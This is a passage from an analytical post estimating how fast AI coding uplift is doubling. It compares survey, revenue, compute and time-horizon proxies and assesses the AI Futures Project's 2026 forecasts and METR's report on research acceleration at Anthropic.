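| Anthropic's staff surveys | Coding uplift − 1 | 2.0 months | 2.0 months |
| The same surveys, corrected for Mythos Preview | Coding uplift − 1 | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |
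| Code merged at Anthropic | Code per contributor | 3.6 months | 2.7 months (coding), 3.6 months (whole job) |
| METR's fixed-task pilot | Speed on one task | 4.7 months | 2.9 months |
| OpenAI's agents on research tasks | Success rate | 4.9 to 7.0 months | 3.8 to 4.6 months |
| METR's survey of technical workers | Whole-job uplift − 1 | 6.9 months | 6.9 months |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue | Combined quarterly revenue | 4.8 months | 3.2 to 8.0 months |
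| A leading company's chips | Compute stock | 6.0 months | not on its own |
| Better algorithms | Algorithmic efficiency | 4.6 months | not on its own |
| Chips and algorithms together | AI labour | 2.6 months | 3.5 to 5.3 months |
| Kwa's model | Effective compute | 3.2 months | 4.9 to 13.6 months |
| Anthropic's level 4 work | Automation share | 1.3 months | 1.2 months |
| OpenAI's internal agents | Tokens used | 1.3 months | none |

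All of these are calculated from the sources' figures, except the corrected survey result, which the AI Futures Project calculated itself. The converted range for revenue uses elasticities from 1.5 down to 0.6. The range for chips and algorithms together runs from the estimate for a company with a fixed human staff to the estimate for one whose staff triples every year.

### Which estimates to use

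The fast end of the range should not be based on Anthropic's level 4 share, which started so close to zero that nobody can say how many times it doubled. It should not be based on token use either, because that measures how much AI people use rather than what they get out of it. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily token use reached $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. At that rate it doubles every 1.4 months, while the agents' odds of completing a research task took about three times as long to double.

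The figures for chips and algorithms are close to the middle of the range only by coincidence. Each covers one ingredient of AI labour, and the combined estimate already includes both, so counting them separately would use the same data twice. The revenue estimate has a similar problem. Its elasticities come from Anthropic's surveys, so it largely reproduces the survey results. Kwa's range comes from educated guesses, and most of it implies slower doubling than later readings suggest.

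The uncorrected staff surveys give a doubling time of 2.0 months, but their last reading covered Mythos Preview, a model above Anthropic's long-run trend, so the corrected figure should replace theirs. The remaining estimates run from 2.7 to 6.9 months, and most are between three and five. The central estimate should be closer to five months than three, because several of the sources probably overstate growth. Employees tend to report how much faster they work rather than how much more value they produce, and that gap has probably widened.

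A reasonable fast end is 3.5 months, the survey result after the correction for Mythos Preview. Using it means accepting the trend in what employees report, though not necessarily the level. A reasonable slow end is seven months. This matches METR's own survey, which asked about value, and is near the middle of the five to ten months that Anthropic's surveys give after corrections for both Mythos Preview and the gap between speed and value. An estimated doubling time is about as likely to be half the true figure as twice it, so the natural central estimate is the geometric mean of the two ends, which is 4.9, or about five months. Kokotajlo's median is also five months, but he used the same surveys, so the match adds little support.

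Not everyone would accept such a fast range. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's records of real work to show that the length of task its agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's time horizons predict. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. His point about reliability is a good reason to keep seven months in the range, because a worker who must check everything an agent does saves less time. But OpenAI's records also show the odds of success doubling about every four months, so they don't support only the slow end of the range.

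### Why the proxies tend to agree

Revenue, compute and algorithmic efficiency all affect one another. If all three suggest that automation is doubling about every five months, their agreement therefore supports that estimate less than agreement among three independent measures would.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop. Better AI produces more output, which pays for more compute and data, which in turn improve AI.

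A rough example shows how closely this ties the proxies together. Suppose a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on compute, and starting to sell advertising raises its revenue by 10%. It then buys 10% more compute, which raises its effective compute by at least 10%. The AI Futures Project expects revenue to grow 5x to 7x while effective compute grows 10x, an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.85, so the extra compute brings in another 7% to 8% in revenue. The company can also run more experiments, which improve its algorithms, so the advertising has sped up all three proxies.

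The resulting improvement in AI is real, so the proxies would not be wrong to rise. The mistake would be to count their rise as three separate pieces of evidence. If three estimates are equally precise and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, then together they are worth

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent estimates. With no correlation, that is 3. At ρ = 0.5 it is 1.5, and at ρ = 0.8 only 1.15, which means that averaging the three estimates reduces the typical error by just 7%. Nobody has measured these correlations for the AI proxies, but they are unlikely to be small over periods of several years.

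The proxies are less tightly linked over a few months, because it takes time to order chips, install them and train a model. Investors' money can also keep compute growing when revenue stalls. Agreement about when growth changed would therefore be more informative than agreement about average growth over several years. If efficiency sped up first and revenue followed two quarters later, advertising could not have been the cause.

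An error in the estimated growth of compute causes an opposite error in the estimated growth of efficiency. The two errors roughly cancel in effective compute, so its growth estimate is more reliable than the estimate for either part.

### Three methods with one answer

The AI Futures Project combined extrapolations of coding uplift, revenue and METR's time horizons in its August 2026 forecast. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave "basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the parameters without working out which dates they implied, and he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence.

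All three methods rely on the same forecast of growth in effective compute. In the Project's model, each method determines how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, and the forecast gives the date when that level is reached. If chip deliveries are delayed, all three dates move later, so agreement among them is not evidence that the forecast is right.

The methods can still disagree about what the milestone requires, but they leave a lot of room to choose guesses that agree. At five months per doubling, the uplift method puts the Automated Coder 21 months after August 2026. With revenue growing 5x to 7x a year, the revenue method would give the same date only if the leading company's run rate at the milestone were 17 to 31 times its August level, or about $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion. That guess is plausible, but so is $300 billion, which would make the date about 11 months earlier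 at growth of 6x a year.

Time horizons allow an even wider range of estimates. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the assumed doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. At that pace, time horizons would become 26 to 40 times as long in 21 months. But Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that they are already around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. Choosing a different set of tasks could therefore account for most of the increase needed to reach the milestone. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the measurements are also getting less certain.

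With so much freedom, a forecaster can let her existing view affect the numbers without noticing. The Project admits in a footnote that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming what they already believed. In April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2028, and the uplift values he chose in August give May 2028. We would expect this match if his earlier view had guided his choices, but also if that view was correct. One way to find out would be to have a different person set the parameters for each method, without seeing the others' choices.

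Kokotajlo also mentions a fourth method that gives a similar date. The scenario *AI 2027* placed the arrival of automated coding 21 months after its publication in April 2025. The Project judges that real progress has gone at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. But the Project wrote the scenario and grades it partly on uplift, so this method is not independent either.

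### How the Project weights the methods

Each forecaster gives every method a weight, and the model combines the results in a weighted mixture. If a forecaster gave uplift a weight of 60% and two other methods 20% each, 60% of her simulated futures would use uplift to set the requirement for an Automated Coder. Agreement between the methods doesn't make the mixture narrower than the individual estimates, so the value of that agreement is overstated only if a forecaster then narrows the result by hand. Kokotajlo did so, making his forecast slightly narrower than the model's.

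Uplift gets the most weight because its value at the milestone is clearer and its growth should be closer to exponential. The Project acknowledges that time horizons are easier to measure than uplift and reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does.

We can compare the methods by how uncertain the milestone is on each measure, counted in doublings. If an Automated Coder could correspond to an uplift from 10x to 50x, the range spans 2.4 doublings of uplift − 1, or 12 months at the central rate. If it could correspond to revenue from $300 billion to $3 trillion, the range spans 3.3 doublings, or 15 months at 6x a year. For time horizons, a 20-fold difference between sets of tasks is 4.3 doublings, or at least 17 months. On these assumptions, the milestone is least uncertain when measured by uplift.

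The starting line for uplift is much less clear. Companies report their revenue, but nobody knows whether coding uplift at Anthropic is 1.5x or 4x, which adds another 2.6 doublings, or 13 months, of uncertainty. The case for giving uplift the most weight is therefore weaker than the finishing line alone suggests. It rests mainly on uplift being closer to what the forecaster wants to know, since a company could earn a trillion dollars without automating its own coding.

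### The three-parameter model

The Project explains the uplift method with a simple model that needs only the current uplift *U*₀, the uplift *U*₁ at which an Automated Coder arrives, and the doubling time *D* of uplift − 1:

months to the Automated Coder = *D* × log₂[(*U*₁ − 1)/(*U*₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo's values of 2x, 20x and five months lead to the 21 months calculated earlier. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give the resulting date as May 2028. Changing the inputs gives these results, counted from the middle of August 2026:

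| Doubling time | Uplift now | Uplift at the milestone | Months (calculated) | Date (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2x | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 3.5 months | 2x | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 7 months | 2x | 20x | 30 | February 2029 |
| 5 months | 1.5x | 20x | 26 | October 2028 |
| 5 months | 4x | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 5 months | 2x | 10x | 16 | December 2027 |
| 5 months | 2x | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

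The doubling time affects the forecast date most. Going from one end of its range to the other moves the date by 15 months, compared with 13 months for the current uplift and 9 for the uplift at the milestone. The doubling time also has the largest effect when each input is wrong by the same percentage. Overestimating it by 10% delays the date by 2.1 months, while overestimating the current uplift by 10% brings the date forward by 1.3 months and overestimating the uplift at the milestone by 10% delays it by 0.7.

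There is an exception when the current uplift is close to 1x. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the lower of METR's two figures from its second trial, as something like a lower bound. From 1.04x, it takes 44 months to reach the Automated Coder instead of 21, because getting from 1.04x to 2x requires more doublings than getting from 2x to 20x. The doubling time matters less as the milestone approaches. At an uplift of 10x, only about one doubling is left, so a doubling time of seven months instead of 3.5 adds less than four months.

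Varying one input at a time understates the uncertainty, because the same evidence informs more than one input. A forecaster who believes Anthropic's surveys will probably choose both a high current uplift and a short doubling time. With an uplift of 4x and a doubling time of 3.5 months, she gets nine months, or May 2027. A sceptic who chooses 1.5x and seven months gets 37 months, or September 2029. The two forecasts are more than two years apart, though both use inputs within the ranges above.

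The uplift at the milestone is uncertain for another reason. A reader of the Project's post objected that no speed-up, however large, shows that AI can do without human programmers. Uplift measures how much faster people work with AI than without it, whereas the Automated Coder is defined by comparing AI working alone with people working without AI. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding instantly but can't do the other 5%. Uplift is then 20x, yet a company that lost its programmers might be unable to finish a single product. If AI could do the last 5% badly, the company might choose to keep the AI rather than the programmers. The figure of 20x is therefore a guess about how hard the last tasks are, and data on current uplift can't settle it.

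### Why growth speeds up near the end

The Project's full model treats coding as a collection of tasks of different difficulty, rather than using a fixed doubling time. The share of tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve with a ceiling above 100%. The current uplift and its growth rate help determine how widely the difficulties are spread. If uplift is growing fast, the remaining tasks must be close together in difficulty, and AI will soon be able to do them all.

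An illustration with a ceiling of 105% shows why the doubling time shortens. As before, assume that automated tasks take no human time, so that uplift is 1 divided by the share of work left to people. Assume also that uplift − 1 is doubling every five months when uplift is 2x, and that the share keeps following the same curve:

| Uplift | Share automated | Doubling time of uplift − 1 (calculated) |
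|---|---|---|
| 2x | 50% | 5.0 months |
| 4x | 75% | 4.6 months |
| 10x | 90% | 3.7 months |
| 20x | 95% | 2.8 months |
| 32x | 97% | 2.1 months |

The doubling time shortens because the curve is still rising as the work left to people approaches zero, and halving that small remainder doubles uplift. In this example, uplift goes from 2x to 20x in 17.7 months instead of 21, or in 16 months with a ceiling of 110%.

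The full model also accounts for automated research speeding up the growth of effective compute, which brings the milestone forward, and for slower growth in staff or compute, which delays it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the full model, says there is a significant chance of such a slowdown in the near future as companies reach limits on chips, investment, recruitment and energy.

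A forecaster who adds the effect of automated research to a measured trend can easily count it twice, because growth measured in 2026 already includes AI's help. The Project's earlier version assumed that people would have achieved the current pace alone, so it underestimated how much effective compute recent gains in capability had required. It therefore underestimated how much more effective compute the Automated Coder would need, which made the forecast too early. The August version corrected this.

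The full model's median uplift at the milestone is 32x. Kokotajlo uses 20x in the simple model because the full model leaves out the possibility that companies might use AI for tasks it does less efficiently than people. Using 32x in the simple model would add 3.5 months.

### The forecasts in August 2026

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead, who wrote the August update, each adjusted the model's output to get a personal forecast for the Automated Coder. These forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The dates in the first three columns of figures come from Lifland and colleagues. The last column shows the doubling time that would produce each median in the simple model, with uplift rising from 2x to 20x.

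| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Equivalent doubling time (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | about 3.5 months |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | about 7 months |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | about 9.5 months |

Kokotajlo's median is half a year earlier than the simple model's date, although he thinks uplift − 1 is currently doubling every five months. He mostly accepted the output of the full model, in which growth speeds up, and moved it one month earlier because of the comparison with *AI 2027*.

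Halstead thought the model was overconfident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he reduced to 60% and 80%. He noted that some of its inputs were months out of date and that he now expected more spending on AI infrastructure.

Lifland added time for errors in the model and shortages of good training data. He had done the same with the Project's previous model, which predicted a similar milestone for December 2028 when his own median was 2030, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. The Project's later revision also supports his caution. When it replaced that model in December 2025, its median for fully automated coding moved three to five years later, and changes to the modelling accounted for more of the shift than new evidence did. Varying the doubling time from 3.5 to seven months moves the date by only 15 months, so a forecaster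 who reports that range as her whole uncertainty is ignoring the larger risk that the model is wrong.

The medians have since reversed direction and moved earlier. Kokotajlo's went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, then to November 2027 in August. Lifland's was mid-2032 in December 2025 and moved two and a half years earlier over the next eight months.

### What changed in November

In November 2026, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can't check whether the pace is likely to last.

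METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

The November update mainly forecasts a later milestone than the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress down. They reach dates in this region by several methods:

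| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, using only runs that match the 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |
| Linear growth in research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

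These methods rely mainly on data from inside Anthropic or on METR's estimate for that company, so they are no more independent than August's three methods. If METR overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates would be too early.

The February date is the least secure. Lifland and colleagues got it by discarding every simulation that didn't match the 1.7x speed-up, which removed more than 96% of them in Kokotajlo's version. The remaining simulations are unusual, and they may match for reasons unrelated to what happened at Anthropic. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2x speed-up in May, the date moved later, because progress in the simulations that met both conditions had been accelerating less sharply.

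Those two speed-ups give another estimate of the doubling time. From May to November, the part of the speed-up that AI added rose from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling every 3.3 months. By Greenblatt's formula for the overall research speed-up, researchers' uplift rose from about 1.6x to 3.7x, so uplift − 1 doubled every 2.8 months. But METR's range is too wide to be very informative on its own. If Anthropic's pace was 1.3 times its historical rate and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the added part rose only from 0.2 to 0.24, a doubling time of 23 months. If the pace was three times the historical rate, the doubling time was two months.

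The report also weakens the reason for setting the fast end at 3.5 months. The correction for Mythos Preview was based on the assumption that Anthropic's models would return to their old trend, and METR's estimate suggests that they haven't. Merged code gives a doubling time of 2.7 months and METR's pilot gives 2.9, so a fast end of about 2.5 months is now easier to defend. The slow end can stay at seven months because the gap between speed and value remains. The geometric mean of 2.5 and seven is 4.2, so the central estimate falls from five months to about four.

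If uplift at Anthropic was 3.7x in November, as Greenblatt's formula implies, 2.8 doublings remain before 20x. If each takes four months, the Automated Coder would arrive in October 2027. The ends of the new range give June 2027 and mid-2028. These dates use researchers' uplift in place of coding uplift, which is probably higher, and they depend on METR's central estimate being right. thezvi warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can dramatically change when things happen, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

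## Testing the estimate against other evidence

A doubling time for uplift − 1 also implies how much AI progress as a whole should speed up, which a forecaster can check against the record. In the August 2026 estimate, coding uplift was 2x and uplift − 1 doubled every five months. At that rate, uplift − 1 would double 2.4 times in a year, from 1 to 5.3, so coding uplift would reach 6.3x.

Greenblatt's formula gives an overall research speed-up of 1.31x at an uplift of 2x and 2.16x at an uplift of 6.3x. AI progress should therefore be 1.65 times as fast in August 2027 as in August 2026. If the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was rising by 15 points a year at the start of that period, it should be rising by about 25 points a year at the end.

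| Doubling time of uplift − 1 | Uplift in August 2027 | Overall research speed-up | Pace of the ECI by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 11.8x | 2.9x | 33 points a year |
| 5 months | 6.3x | 2.2x | 25 points a year |
| 7 months | 4.3x | 1.8x | 21 points a year |

All these figures are calculated. They apply coding uplift to the whole of a researcher's job, so they probably exaggerate the acceleration.

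The difference would be hard to see within the year, because most of the acceleration comes near the end. With a doubling time of five months, the index gains 19 points over the year instead of 15. A single unusual model could hide a four-point difference or create a false one. The AI Futures Project's correction for Claude Mythos Preview was equal to about half a year of progress, or more than seven points at this pace.

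### The record of the public index

Epoch AI's scores for four leading models show how the index has grown:

| Model | Release | ECI | Points per year since the previous model (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 15.7 |

The apparent steady acceleration in the last column depends heavily on single scores. If GPT-5 had scored two points higher, the index would have risen faster before its release than after it. Epoch AI's trend for the best score at each date is steadier, at 14 points a year since September 2024. Growth had sped up earlier that year, too soon for AI assistance to be a likely cause.

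A steady rise in the index until mid-2026 is compatible with the August estimate. Projecting that estimate backwards gives an uplift of only 1.19x in August 2025. The overall speed-up then averages 1.03x in the year before that date and 1.16x in the year after, so the index should have risen about 12% faster in the second year. That is an increase from 14 points a year to 15.7, which is too small to detect in such uneven data.

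Anthropic's staff surveys imply a change that should be much easier to see. If uplift rose from 1.25x in September 2025 to 4x in April 2026, then by the same formula the public index's growth should rise from 14 points a year to almost 23. The index showed no such change by the summer, which is evidence against the surveys unless something delayed or hid the effect.

### How uplift can rise while the index stays steady

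The scale of the index explains part of this. At 15 points a year, the index gains 6.25 points in five months. If each gain of 6.25 points doubles uplift − 1, linear growth in the index and exponential growth in uplift − 1 describe the same progress. The index has to accelerate only once AI speeds up research noticeably.

The index would bend upward later if faster research took time to produce better released models. Researchers need time to turn faster work into better algorithms, and Chan, Winter and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. The company may then test the model for months before releasing it. With a total delay of six months, the index in August 2027 would reflect the uplift of February 2027, which is 3.3x on the August estimate, and would be rising by about 21 points a year instead of 25. A delay can't prevent the bend indefinitely, so if the index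 were still rising by only 14 to 16 points a year at the end of 2027, either the uplift estimate or the formula would have to be wrong.

A slowdown in compute could also hide AI's contribution, but only if the slowdown were large. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, its growth without the additional AI help would have to fall to about 4x a year (10^(1/1.65)) to cancel a 1.65-fold acceleration. Outsiders would probably notice a slump that large in chip sales and company spending.

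Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might also be speeding up progress only in narrow capabilities, such as optimising code. An index that combines dozens of benchmarks could then rise steadily even while AI improved rapidly at the few tasks that matter for its own development. A forecaster can check this by separating the benchmarks for coding and AI research from the rest. If scores on those benchmarks are also rising no faster than before, this explanation is wrong.

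A single bottleneck is the hardest possibility to rule out. In an example from Chan, Padarath and colleagues, AI does most research tasks, but progress hardly speeds up because people still have to set the direction. Automating that last task could then accelerate progress dramatically while barely changing the measured share of automation, so in that case a steady index would be poor evidence that progress will remain steady.

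### Anthropic's unreleased models

According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's own threshold for this kind of acceleration is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI rather than more compute or other inputs. In September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. By early November, it had warned in its application to list its shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

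METR based its November report on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

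Much of this did not show up in the public index because Anthropic had not released the models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration had already risen from at least 1.5x in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7x in a later one.

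METR's result is a test of the August estimate, because the forecasters made that estimate without it. The table shows how much faster than before October 2025 Anthropic's progress should have been, on average, over the following year:

| Assumed uplift | Doubling time of uplift − 1 | Predicted acceleration (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 2x in August 2026 | 5 months | 1.2x |
| 2x in August 2026 | 3.5 months | 1.2x |
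| 4x in April 2026 | 5 months | 1.6x |
| 4x in April 2026 | 3.5 months | 1.7x |

The August estimate fails this test. Its prediction of 1.2x is well below METR's 1.9x, and below the 1.7x that remains if AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Only a higher level of uplift brings the prediction close to METR's figure; a shorter doubling time doesn't. The result is therefore much better evidence about the level of uplift than about how fast it doubles. It also makes the 4x from Anthropic's April survey more plausible than it seemed when compared with the public index.

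This conclusion depends on Greenblatt's exponents and on METR's guess about the cause. Excluding training compute still leaves other possible causes, such as more compute for experiments, more staff and better data. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a blog post from November, summarises an argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it costs more than the last. If much of Anthropic's acceleration came from higher spending, less uplift is needed to explain the rest.

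The 1.9x figure is also an average over a year. METR found that AI's contribution grew over that year, so the speed-up in October was probably above the average. The AI Futures Project's November update used 1.7x as the current speed-up, which would make the 3.7x uplift derived from it too low.

Staff reports are a separate check on the doubling time. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. From 4x in April, the multiple would have reached 7.9x by October if it doubled every five months, and 10.8x if it doubled every 3.5 months. The reported 12x corresponds to a doubling time of 3.2 months, so the surveys' trend continued slightly faster than the corrected estimate. However, METR relied on informal Slack polls and interviews, and people with access to the best model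 may gain more than their colleagues. The gap between speed and value may also have kept widening.

METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its main conclusions, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster, and promised that Anthropic would do its own analysis.

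The newer central estimate of four months already incorporates METR's report, so only later data can test it. Starting from an uplift of 3.7x in November 2026, a four-month doubling time implies an overall research speed-up of 2.5x by May 2027, compared with 3.3x for a doubling time of 2.5 months and 2.1x for seven months. Another measurement as imprecise as METR's probably couldn't distinguish between these predictions.

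### Time horizons and real research tasks

METR's time horizons have grown faster than we would expect from the index alone. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR found that the length of tasks that AI completes half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are 4.2 months from the UK AI Security Institute, for the horizon at 80% reliability, and roughly four months from Anthropic.

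Small corrections can account for differences of this size. In METR's January table, the time horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, a doubling time of 3.7 months. In March, METR corrected an error that had inflated the values for recent models by up to a quarter. If the Opus 4.5 value falls by a fifth and the Sonnet 3.7 value stays the same, the doubling time becomes 4.3 months.

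The August estimate implies a change of about the same size. The overall speed-up rose from 1.07x to 1.31x in the year to August 2026, which should have shortened a doubling time of 4.3 months to 3.5. But Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. A model with a horizon of 64 hours might look much the same as one with 30. The test therefore becomes imprecise just when AI's effect on research should start to show.

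Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reads OpenAI's records of real research work as showing that the 80% time horizon stayed near 15 minutes from January to July 2026. If it had doubled every four months, it would have reached 42 minutes.

This is a serious mismatch, but OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks still rose considerably between March and October. The 80% horizon can stay short while agents improve. Suppose a fifth of tasks of every length require something agents lack, such as knowledge of an undocumented system. Agents could then never complete more than 80% of tasks of any length, so they could become far better at four-hour tasks without moving the 80% horizon much beyond the shortest ones.

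If that explanation is right and people must do a fifth of the work themselves, uplift cannot exceed 5x, far below the 20x in Kokotajlo's forecast of an Automated Coder. Uplift can keep doubling only if agents eventually become reliable on the remaining fifth and the 80% horizon starts to rise. If that horizon is still near 15 minutes when reported uplift is well above 5x, either the surveys are wrong or OpenAI's tasks are unlike the work Anthropic's staff have in mind.

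Naam also argues that the feedback loop from AI to better AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure corresponds to the product of elasticities in the self-sustaining condition, the product is now 0.1 to 0.2, and growth would settle at 1.1 to 1.25 times its rate without the loop. A lasting speed-up of 1.7x would require a product of about 0.4 (calculated), which is still below the threshold of 1. METR's finding therefore conflicts with Naam's estimate of the loop's strength, but not with his claim that the loop can't yet sustain itself. He wrote in September, before METR's report, and acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same.

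### How earlier forecasts fared

When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* in August 2026, it compared how far each quantity had actually moved with how far it had moved in the scenario by the same date. The overall grade, 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, depends on which measures the Project includes and how it combines them.

Uplift did worse than most other measures, partly because the Project has lowered its estimate of what uplift was when the scenario began. Suppose a scenario has uplift − 1 start at 0.3 and double every six months, reaching 1.2 after a year. Suppose also that the actual value starts at 0.15, doubles just as fast and reaches 0.6 after a year. The scenario reached 0.6 in half that time, so the grade is 50%, even though the forecast doubling time was right. The Project accepts that uplift is behind schedule, but finds "pace" a less natural way to describe the shortfall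 in this case.

The grade also depends on what the Project counts. In August it removed predictions about benchmarks for mid-2025 and compute for late 2025, and it began to estimate uplift separately for public and internal models. Its largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion, which has little to do with the pace of research. The scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", matched events well, but the next section predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects, which had not happened.

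METR's November report changed the comparison with *AI 2027*. The scenario had looked too fast in August, but thezvi judges that a twofold acceleration at Anthropic is several months ahead of it. Both judgements can be right, because a company can be behind the scenario on some measures and ahead on others.

More cautious forecasters also missed the acceleration. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR study in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave it 8%. A tripling is much more than METR has found so far, so those forecasts could still prove right.

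### Measurements that would replace the proxies

AI companies could settle much of this with data they have or could collect. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation and its effects, and Cunningham and colleagues list the figures needed for economic models of AI research. Research spending broken down by input would be among the most useful data.

The growth rate of research effort is the average of its inputs' exponential growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. Suppose a company spends 30% of its research budget on staff, whose number grows 2.5x a year, 60% on compute for experiments, which grows 3.3x a year, and 10% on running AI researchers. If that last input grows 10x a year, total research effort grows 3.4x. If it grows 100-fold every six months, as coding inference's share of OpenAI's research compute recently did, total effort grows 6.8x. With algorithmic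 efficiency growing 3x a year, the return to research works out to 0.9 in the first case and less than 0.6 in the second. Outsiders don't know which case is closer to the truth.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues also suggest measuring internal and external compute use separately. If a company runs twice as many agents for its researchers while customer use also doubles, it may just be growing. A shift towards internal use is better evidence of automation. Compute's share of total research spending is easy to calculate from existing accounts, but it also rises when a company runs larger training runs or chip prices go up.

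Records of how researchers spend their time would test other assumptions. AI-assisted software could classify what is on a researcher's screen as coding, designing experiments, directing agents or checking their work. If the company still had suitable records from before AI, this data would replace Kwa's guess that coding took half of researchers' time then. It would also show whether researchers spend more of the day checking agents' work as agents do more, which would limit uplift. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that such software raises privacy concerns and can't measure mental effort or thinking away from the computer.

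To find out how much each new model adds, companies could randomly assign successive models to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues want trials that measure the benefit of extra capability, instead of comparing AI with no AI. Models one ECI point apart would be too similar, because a trial would have to distinguish a 9% gain from a 15% gain. At the same rates, models eight points apart (about half a year of progress) would give gains of 2.0x and 3.1x (calculated). METR's fixed-task pilot used this design on a single task. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would also compare people working with AI, people working alone and AI working alone, which would show how much the people still contribute.

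Such trials measure people's productivity, but people who work faster may still have to wait for compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Greenblatt's formula implies that the answers for AI R&D should be about 1.46x for researchers, 1.37x for compute and 2x for both. If managers answered that doubling either one alone would hardly help, compute would be a much tighter bottleneck than the formula assumes, and a given productivity uplift would speed up progress less.

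Most of these measures record automation only after it has happened. Companies might also define the categories differently, or understate automation to avoid regulation, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues want independent organisations to check the results. If companies consider the data too sensitive to publish, they could report it confidentially to governments.

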